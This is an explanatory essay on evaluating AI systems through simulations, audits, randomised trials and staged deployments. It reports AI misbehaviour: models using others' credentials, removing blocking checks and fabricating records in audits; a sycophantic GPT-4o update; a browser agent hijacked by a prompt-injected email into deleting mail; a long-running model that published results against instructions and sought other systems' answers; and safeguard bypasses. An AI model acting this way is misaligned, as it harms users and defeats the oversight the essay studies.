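This makes the method usable for agents, but the model that tried to tell the sessions apart was based on GPT-5.4, and a more capable model may notice flaws it missed. OpenAI has since acknowledged in *How we measure alignment* that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal a test and influence a model's behaviour. The researchers also forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave, but checked the simulation's accuracy only against GPT-5.4, the model that had produced the original sessions.

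The researchers acknowledge that the record of the original session is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. An agent with a new ability is especially likely to do so. If the old model gave up on a locked database and the new one finds a way in, the record doesn't include the database's contents, so the imitating model has to invent them. The invented data can be plausible, but it can't show whether the real database would have triggered an alarm or contained a customer's medical history. A developer can still learn that the new model tries to break in, which may be the most important finding.

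OpenAI also uses AI agents to audit models for failures like this. These auditors can change the tasks and surroundings, watch how the model responds and try again. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost data without telling the user. Because the auditors build situations to provoke misbehaviour, their results don't measure how often customers would encounter it. But if the model has used a colleague's password even once in an audit, the developer can keep passwords out of its reach in the first trial without knowing how often it would use them.

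## What randomised trials with people add

Audits and simulations show what a model does, but much of its benefit or harm depends on how people use it. Users leave out details, ignore good advice and follow bad advice. An uplift trial captures the effects of these habits by comparing people who have an AI model with people who don't.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly choose which volunteers use the model. This makes the groups with and without it alike on average, so a difference in their results too large to be luck probably comes from the model. If volunteers could choose for themselves, the more skilled or more motivated might mostly choose the model, and nobody could tell whether they did well because of it.

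The volunteers should resemble the people the developer is concerned about. A trial with students, for example, shows little about how much a model would help a trained virologist.

The tools that the control group may use determine what the trial measures. If the control group has the internet but no AI, the trial measures the total effect of having a model. That comparison suits OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological threats, which takes the tools of 2021 as its baseline. A company deciding whether to replace one model with another would learn more if the control group used the older model.

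Researchers also name a primary outcome, the one result by which they will judge the trial, before they see any data. If they instead tested 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the model had no effect.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. It depends on the number of participants and, for outcomes such as completing a task, on how many of them succeed. A trial with low power often produces a null result, meaning no significant difference, even when the model helps. A null result suggests that the model makes little difference if the confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is narrow and around zero. If the interval is wide, the trial was probably too small to show whether the model helps.

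### Beginners in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could give a beginner dangerous laboratory skills, which is the fear behind many biological evaluations. There was reason for concern, because frontier models had outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But experts wrote many of the benchmark questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

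The researchers recruited 153 adults around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Over eight weeks, the volunteers worked alone on five laboratory tasks chosen to represent the skills needed to produce a virus. The 76 controls could search the web, watch YouTube and read forums, but the researchers blocked AI tools, email and messaging. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who marked the work didn't know which group it came from.

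Four of the AI users (5.2%) and five of the controls (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the primary outcome. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.24 to 2.62, so the model might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and about 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. With so few successes, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They would have needed about 430 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the doubling, according to a standard formula.

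Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and AI users had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than the count suggests, but partial progress is still a useful measure when hardly anyone finishes a task.

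The volunteers' behaviour helps explain the gap between benchmarks and results. AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of these users never uploaded an image for the model to examine. On the one task where the researchers checked, heavier AI users did no better than lighter users. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a manual skill. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think the models were helping them less, while controls became more convinced that AI would have helped.

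Developers have to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Hong and colleagues' results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied a typical beginner's success several times over, but they don't rule out a doubling, so they would not justify removing those safeguards. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst case.

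### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Researchers led by the University of Oxford ran a larger trial with an easier task, in which participants had to work out what might be wrong with a patient and what to do about it. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* reports that 1,298 people in Britain worked through medical scenarios written with doctors, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. According to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*, the researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use their usual resources, such as a search engine, the National Health Service website or their own experience.

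The researchers also tested the three models on their own. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that language models now excel at standardised tests of medical knowledge. But in the trial, people using the chatbots identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

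One likely reason is that an examination question already contains the important symptoms. A person talking to a chatbot has to decide which symptoms to mention and may not know that a stiff neck matters more than a sleepless night. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary that cites the trial, describes diagnosing from incomplete information as a central skill of clinicians. A developer could train a chatbot to ask better questions, but would need another trial with people to find out whether that worked.

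The trial was also a proxy, because participants were given a written description of an illness and did not have the illness themselves. This avoided putting real patients at risk, but a sick person can notice new symptoms and has a stronger reason to persist.

A health service could use this result when deciding whether to send people to a chatbot before they see a doctor. The trial gives no reason to expect that the models tested would improve people's decisions. The UCSF commentary goes further and advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) for now. That advice may be prudent, but the trial showed only that chatbots were no better than the control group's alternatives, not that they were worse.

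### Programmers who thought AI was saving them time

METR's trial studied expert software developers doing their own jobs. Earlier experiments had found that AI sped up artificial coding tasks by 21% and 56%. Studies in real workplaces had also found gains, but they used measures such as lines of code, which AI can increase without getting more work done.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to work on large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor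 with Anthropic's Claude models. Because the tasks were listed before the coin toss, nobody could make AI look better by redefining the work. Each programmer worked under both conditions, which reduced the effect of differences in skill.

The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted even larger reductions, of 39% and 38%.

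Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, including faults in the experiment, and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown. Many of these were specific to experienced people working on mature projects with strict standards, so a beginner building something new might have gained time. The estimate is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower. For other developers, the most useful finding is that people can use a tool for months and still misjudge whether it saves them time. A company that cut its staff because its programmers reported working 20% faster could have made an expensive mistake.

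METR began another experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, mistakenly describes the estimate for the returning programmers as "essentially unchanged", possibly because it misread METR's minus sign, which stands for less time.

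METR doesn't trust its new estimates, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR thinks AI probably speeds programmers up now, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

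Without a sound trial, companies tend to rely on what people report. In a May 2026 survey by METR, the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Of the groups studied, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, possibly because they remembered the earlier trial. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's later review of Anthropic, whose employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered those answers very weak evidence. It estimated that the company's progress had sped up about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and noted that a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

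Speed may also be the wrong outcome to measure for some decisions. *Vibe Coding* cites automatically recorded data on 22,000 programmers. Their individual gains persisted, but bugs, incidents and code review time grew several times faster. These data come from ordinary work rather than a randomised trial, so AI may not have caused all of the increase. A company that cares about reliability should make failures the primary outcome and follow the code after release.

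### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

A trial of an AI tool in live professional work exposes third parties, such as patients, to the tool's mistakes. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, introduced AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes and warns them of possible errors. OpenAI, its partner in studying the tool, notes that frontier models often outperform experts on diagnostic reasoning, but health services have been slow to turn this ability into better care.

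Penda built up to the trial in stages, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Clinicians first used a version that gave advice only on request. Penda's quality team then reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with unsafe advice in up to about 3% of cases, so it supported a cautious next step but not unsupervised use. Before the new version went live, staff also tried to make it fail.

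The new version ran in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert, but they made every decision themselves. From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half it ran in "shadow mode", recording its warnings without displaying them. The first month was for training and repairs. Staff who watched clinicians at work that month found that the system had become too slow to be useful. Any employee could report a safety concern, and Penda's quality team reviewed each report. A Kenyan ethics committee approved the study. It required no patient consent beyond Penda's general form, because the research did not change the care patients would have received during the rollout.

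The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. But 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without AI, which was not a significant difference. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

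The safety reports show a problem with shadow mode. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the control group, and the tool had recorded several red alerts that nobody could see. In the AI group, an infant died during the first month, when red alerts did not always appear. The reviewers thought that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths, and they found no case in which its advice had caused harm. Penda had good reason not to show every clinician a tool it was still testing, but a future trial could have a senior clinician see the most urgent hidden alerts.

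A further trial found no clear sign that fewer errors in the notes led to healthier patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. This time patients gave written consent. The primary outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of controls.

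The controls did slightly better in those raw figures, but some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with an interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. That amounts to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. This null result is more informative than the one from the biology laboratory because it makes a large benefit unlikely. A small benefit remains possible, and doctors again judged the AI group's notes and treatment plans to be better.

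The evidence on safety is weaker. Reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial could not detect rare harms. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions might take more than 100,000 patients. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinician's final say was therefore an important part of what the trial tested, and the results would not support letting the tool prescribe by itself.

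For Penda, the two studies justify keeping a tool that improves records and costs about four cents a patient. A health ministry hoping to reduce treatment failures should want a larger trial before paying for the tool nationally.

### Old models, safe substitutes and slow answers

The most common complaint about these trials is that they tested models that developers have since replaced. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models while Hong and colleagues were still running laboratory sessions, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Agweyu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and published about a year later. By then, they regarded their findings as a benchmark for that period rather than a lasting estimate.

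How much this matters depends on the result. If mid-2025 models had tripled beginners' success in the laboratory, a developer could reasonably have assumed that later models would help at least as much. A null result goes out of date sooner, because a better model may help where the older one didn't. The older trials are still useful for judging proxies, since they show that a model can score well on benchmarks and still help users little. But a developer can't assume that the gap between scores and benefit will stay the same size. METR's estimate for its returning programmers went from a slowdown to a speed-up in about a year, although the newer figure is unreliable.

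Trials of dangerous abilities also have to use substitutes, because no ethics committee should let volunteers make a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. These choices made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. But the volunteers could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and an attacker might be more determined than a paid student. Some of these differences overstate an attacker's chances and others understate them, so nobody can correct the result by simply raising or lowering it. Unlike any written test, the trial still tested whether people could turn a model's advice into physical work.

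For a company that releases a model every few months, the hardest objection to answer is that trials are slow. A trial cannot inform a decision that the company must make before the results arrive. Researchers can save time by measuring partial progress, which takes fewer participants than measuring rare successes. A company can also begin with a limited deployment and randomise who gets access, as Penda did, so that it learns from a rollout it was planning anyway.

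Researchers could save more time with a standing trial, which would keep the same laboratory, ethics approval, recruitment process and marking scheme, and test each important new model with new volunteers. Some volunteers in each round would use an older model, so that researchers could tell whether a change in the results came from the new model or from differences between groups of volunteers. Penda's tool already suits this approach because its designers made the underlying model replaceable, and a new model could run in shadow mode before any clinician relied on it.

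METR's second experiment shows that rerunning a trial is harder than following the same instructions again. METR is considering several design changes, each with a drawback.

| Change | Problem it would reduce | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | People refuse to work without AI | More money, and less time to observe how habits change |
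| The same set tasks for everyone | People hold back the tasks that suit AI best | Less like their real work |
| AI for all of a person's tasks or for none | People hold back the tasks that suit AI best | More refusals, and less power to detect an effect |

If a standing trial compared each new model only with the one before it, no participant would have to give up AI, but the trial might miss a gradual increase in danger. Five releases that each raised beginners' success by 20% would together multiply it by about 2.5, and a trial with 153 people would probably miss all five increases.

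## What limited deployments have revealed

Most new AI capabilities reach people without a randomised trial. Iterative deployment, in which the developer widens access step by step, is cheaper than a trial and can start within days. But the developer usually decides who takes part, what to measure and how much to publish.

The table compares five cases, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

| Case | What the tests suggested | Who got access first | What the developer watched | What changed |
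|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a text generator (2019) | It could write convincing fake news | Everyone, but only to smaller versions | Effects of the decision to withhold it | OpenAI released the full model after nine months |
| An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT (2025) | Good scores, though some testers were uneasy | A small group of users, then everyone | Ratings, preferences and usage | OpenAI withdrew the update |
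| Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in a web browser (2025) | Attackers could still hijack it | 1,000 volunteers | Attacks and unsafe behaviour | Anthropic improved the defences and widened access |
| A model for long-running tasks (2026) | Nothing that revealed the later failures | Some OpenAI staff | The model's actions | OpenAI paused access, then restored it with new safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding security flaws (2026) | It was dangerous in the wrong hands | About 50 organisations | Flaws found and repaired | Anthropic added partners, then released a similar model with safeguards |

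### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the company changed course in May and began releasing successively larger versions. OpenAI released the full model in November. By then, the feared harms had not appeared and alternatives were available.

Nobody can tell from GPT-2's staged release whether the caution worked. The delay may have prevented some harm, or GPT-2 may never have been dangerous enough to cause it. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staging had been particularly useful, because others could easily replicate the work, but thought it might set a useful precedent. Holding a model back gains only as much time as competitors need to catch up, and that time helps little unless somebody uses it to prepare. Seven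 years later, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and tried to use the time to prepare.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

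The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who try each model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its pre-launch checks tested for it. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version.

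OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Unlike most limited deployments, OpenAI's A/B tests had a comparison group, but they failed because they measured the wrong outcome. Among other changes, the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI looked at the same kind of ratings in the tests. A model that has learned to please users will get good ratings from them, so testing with more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

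The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the human testers. OpenAI agrees that it made the wrong call. But testers may also feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI doesn't say how often that happens, so the right call was harder to see beforehand. A vague complaint need not block a launch, but it should prompt a closer look. A few more days of long, personal conversations with the model would have been far less disruptive than withdrawing it from everyone.

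OpenAI also exposed far more people than it needed to. It recognised the problem after about two days of general use. Pausing the rollout at 1% of weekly users would have limited the update to about five million people, probably enough to produce the same complaints. But the pause would have helped only if someone had read what those users wrote instead of counting their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

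OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, announce even subtle updates and sometimes run an extra trial with volunteers. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. This promise matters most because the company already had the warning in April but no rule for acting on it.

### A browser agent with a thousand volunteers

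Anthropic started with far fewer people when it piloted an agent that could read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The pilot, announced on 26 August 2025, was open to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In one test before Anthropic added new defences, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking.

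Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* gives results for 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% of the time with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the defences cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic ran these tests in a mode where the agent mostly acts without asking. Users could instead have it ask before risky actions such as purchases.

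Publishing the 11.2% figure was useful because volunteers could see that about one deliberate attack in nine would work. But a user's risk also depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an agent opens 1,000 pages a month and one page in 100,000 contains an attack. At an 11.2% success rate, successful attacks would affect about one person a month in a pilot of 1,000 users and about 11,000 a month among ten million users. Laboratory tests can estimate the success rate, but measuring how often attacks occur requires real use. A small pilot may still understate the danger, because criminals have little reason to write attacks for a product that few people have.

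Anthropic blocked the agent from some kinds of website, including financial services. It looked for volunteers whose computers were not used for anything safety-critical or sensitive, and advised them to keep the agent away from financial, legal and medical information. These limits protected the volunteers but also removed many of the situations in which an attack would do the most damage, so the absence of successful attacks would give little reason to trust the agent with a bank account.

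Two days before the announcement, Willison wrote that he expected the whole idea of such a browser extension to be "fatally flawed". He gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of its announcement to the risks. In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers, citing better defences, and later released it to every paying customer. The success rates it has published are hard to compare.

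| Test | Version tested | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 123 cases, August 2025 | Pilot version with new defences | 11.2% |
| Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Stronger attacks from professional testers, at general release | Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| The same stronger attacks | Opus 5 with current safeguards | 0% |

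The last two figures come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. By then Anthropic had retired its original test because no attack in it succeeded against the newest models. The tests differ in their settings as well as their attacks, so dividing 16.7 by 1.4 doesn't show how wrong the earlier figure was. Still, someone who took 1.4% in November as the chance that any attack would succeed would have been far too optimistic. A success rate depends on the attackers as much as on the defences, so the current zero may rise once attackers have had a year to work on getting past those defences.

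The defences have clearly improved, but it is also unclear how much the pilot contributed. Anthropic trains its models and safeguards on a library of attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. It doesn't say how many of these attacks came from pilot users, or how many of those users were harmed. Laboratory work might account for most of the improvement. That matters for the ethical case, because van de Poel accepts an experiment on society only if there is no other reasonable way to learn.

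The product also changed between the pilot and the general release. If an automated check finds an action safe and consistent with the user's request, the agent now takes it by default without asking for confirmation. The volunteers confirmed actions one by one, so their experience is weak evidence about an agent that mostly acts without confirmation.

### Failures that appeared only in long tasks

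In July 2026, OpenAI described a period in which only its own staff used a new long-running model. OpenAI had designed the model to work on hard problems for very long periods without supervision, and the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the internal deployment showed that this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside the limits it had been given.

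OpenAI reports that in one case the model posted its results on a public website, although it had been told to share them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The disclosure seems to have caused no harm, but OpenAI could not undo it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private answers to a problem it was supposed to solve.

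Existing tests had missed this behaviour, partly because each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something the user would not have approved. Tests with short tasks give a model little opportunity to behave this way, and a monitor that checks one action at a time may not detect it.

OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to remember them better. It built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has looked at it. It also gave users more ways to see what the model was doing.

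Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is a good example of how a limited deployment should work, because a small group used the model, somebody was watching, and the company stopped when it saw a problem. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks or failures there were before and after, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. The company already knew about the situations it replayed, so success on them doesn't show that the safeguards will catch a new kind of failure.

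The blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account, but objects to treating the failures as a monitoring problem. Thezvi argues that a model that works around its restrictions to finish a task is misaligned, and that a more capable successor will find ways around the monitor too. In thezvi's view, a developer that patches one failure after another is "sitting on a time bomb", but iterative deployment can work if the developer uses it to find the underlying problem.

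OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions, which deals with one cause of the behaviour, and added a monitor, which mostly limits the damage. The next long-running model will be a better test than the replays, since it may fail in ways that the new tests do not cover. People learned of these incidents partly because the model was open about what it had done, as thezvi points out. If a model acted outside its limits and hid the evidence, the deployment might look like a success.

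### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its test results. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in a version of the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, according to The Decoder.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that could use it to repair important software before other developers released an equally capable model. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and had no plans to make the model generally available. It also warned partners not to leave the model unsupervised where it could do hard-to-reverse damage.

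Anthropic chose partners based on how much damage an attack on them could do. In June it invited about 150 more, in fields such as power, water and health care, and required each to meet security requirements. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people, as Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports. Choosing partners by potential damage is a sensible way to decide who most needs protection, but it lets a private company decide which public services get help first. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was reportedly still negotiating its access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

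Anthropic said on 22 May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. That comparison has no control group, and Mozilla's staff may have searched harder the second time or learned from the first search how to use a model well. Giving both models the same code and the same number of hours would have separated the model's contribution from the staff's.

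Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious. If the rest were similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 real, serious flaws.

Flaws were repaired much more slowly than they were found. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to software maintainers, 75 had been patched. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, couldn't keep up and asked Anthropic to slow its reports. The slow pace of repair was probably the deployment's most useful finding, and testing the model alone would not have revealed it. A benchmark can count the flaws a model finds, but users are safer only after someone writes a repair and they install it. If flaws are found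 faster than they are repaired, giving defenders a head start protects users less than the number of discoveries suggests.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He was suspicious of a report with so many discoveries and so few patches, and objected most to Anthropic's refusal to release the details.

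Anthropic has a reasonable explanation for the patches. Researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that time remained. Publishing the details early would also help attackers. Schneier offers no data for his claim about other models, and the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. But he is right that secrecy makes the claims hard to check. The independent firms' reviews are better evidence than the model's own ratings, and outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps its promise to publish details after the patches.

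### From vetted partners to the public

In the same May update, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. In early June, it still described the safeguards it needed as ones "we have yet to develop", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

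Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to vetted partners, but has much stronger safeguards. Classifiers screen for dangerous requests in areas such as cybersecurity and pass most of them to the weaker Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks in Anthropic's pre-release tests. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) reports that a company executive attributed the timing of Fable 5's release to greater confidence in the safeguards. Nolan also notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier.

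The safeguards may have become good enough in that week, or the earlier statements may have been more cautious than the engineers' private view. A commercial motive is a good reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on the company's confidence, though it doesn't show that the release was premature. Project Glasswing could provide little such evidence because its partners were vetted defenders using a less restricted model, so their work could not show whether the safeguards would stop a criminal.

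When it announced the project, Anthropic planned to try new safeguards first on an Opus model that posed less risk. This is a good idea for other first tests too, because a developer can learn how users try to get past a filter before relying on it to block anything very dangerous. The evidence is still imperfect, since attackers have more reason to keep trying when the model is more capable.

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that also blocks a larger number of harmless requests.

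Anthropic maintains that weaker models could have found the flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had seen Amazon's report, thought the government's response did not match its contents. Whoever is right, the episode shows the value of deciding beforehand how serious a bypass must be to justify a suspension. Anthropic has since begun working with other companies to draft a common scale for rating bypasses, based partly on how much a bypass adds to existing tools and how many kinds of attack it allows.

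Project Glasswing continued after the wider release. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the project's members would move to one of three levels of access for security professionals. Limited deployment has therefore become a lasting arrangement for the most dangerous skills, as well as a step towards general release. Its safety depends on vetting each new member, which gets harder as the group grows.

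### What small deployments find and miss

The main argument for limited deployment is that users do things testers did not think of. OpenAI's tests did not cover what its model would do when a long task ran into a restriction, and nobody could have predicted from a measure of Mythos Preview's skill how tired the maintainers would be. A deployment can reveal problems like these without anyone foreseeing them, but someone still has to notice them and have the authority to act, which is where the checks on GPT-4o failed.

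The first users are rarely typical. Volunteers and employees tend to know more about AI than later customers, and developers try to exclude anyone who might misuse the product. A small deployment is therefore likely to understate misuse and mistakes by careless users. It can also overstate other failures. OpenAI's staff could give their model longer and harder tasks than most customers would, so failures might be more common inside the company than outside.

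A control group would help, and a developer with a waiting list could easily create one. Anthropic, which had a waiting list for its browser agent, could have chosen the first 1,000 users by lottery and compared them with 1,000 people still waiting, for example by counting how many in each group had an account broken into. But if such break-ins normally affected 1% of people and the agent doubled that rate, the comparison would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting the increase. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 2,300 people in each group.

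Limited deployments are too small to detect rarer harms. If none of 1,000 users is harmed, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean 30,000 victims among ten million customers.

Outsiders also learn only what the developer publishes. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o and the long-running model candidly describe the company's own mistakes or failures, but a few examples can't show how common failures are. Developers could publish the number of users and tasks, the number of incidents at each level of severity, and who discovered them. Ideally they would commit to this before the deployment starts, so that they can't leave out an embarrassing figure later. Anthropic did something similar when it promised to report on Project Glasswing within 90 days, and it published its first results after 45. But it did not commit to particular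 measures of success, so it could decide afterwards which numbers to emphasise.

### Whether the public are test subjects

Critics object that iterative deployment experiments on people who never agreed to it. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi made this objection in a 2023 opinion article in The Hill, *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. He was responding to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had called "gradual iterative deployment" the best way to address the safety problems of AI. Mizrahi found the phrase empty because releasing a product repeatedly does not by itself fix its faults, and he argued that nobody would accept the same approach from a company selling a drug with known safety problems. He wanted developers to test their products on informed volunteers under controlled conditions before public release.

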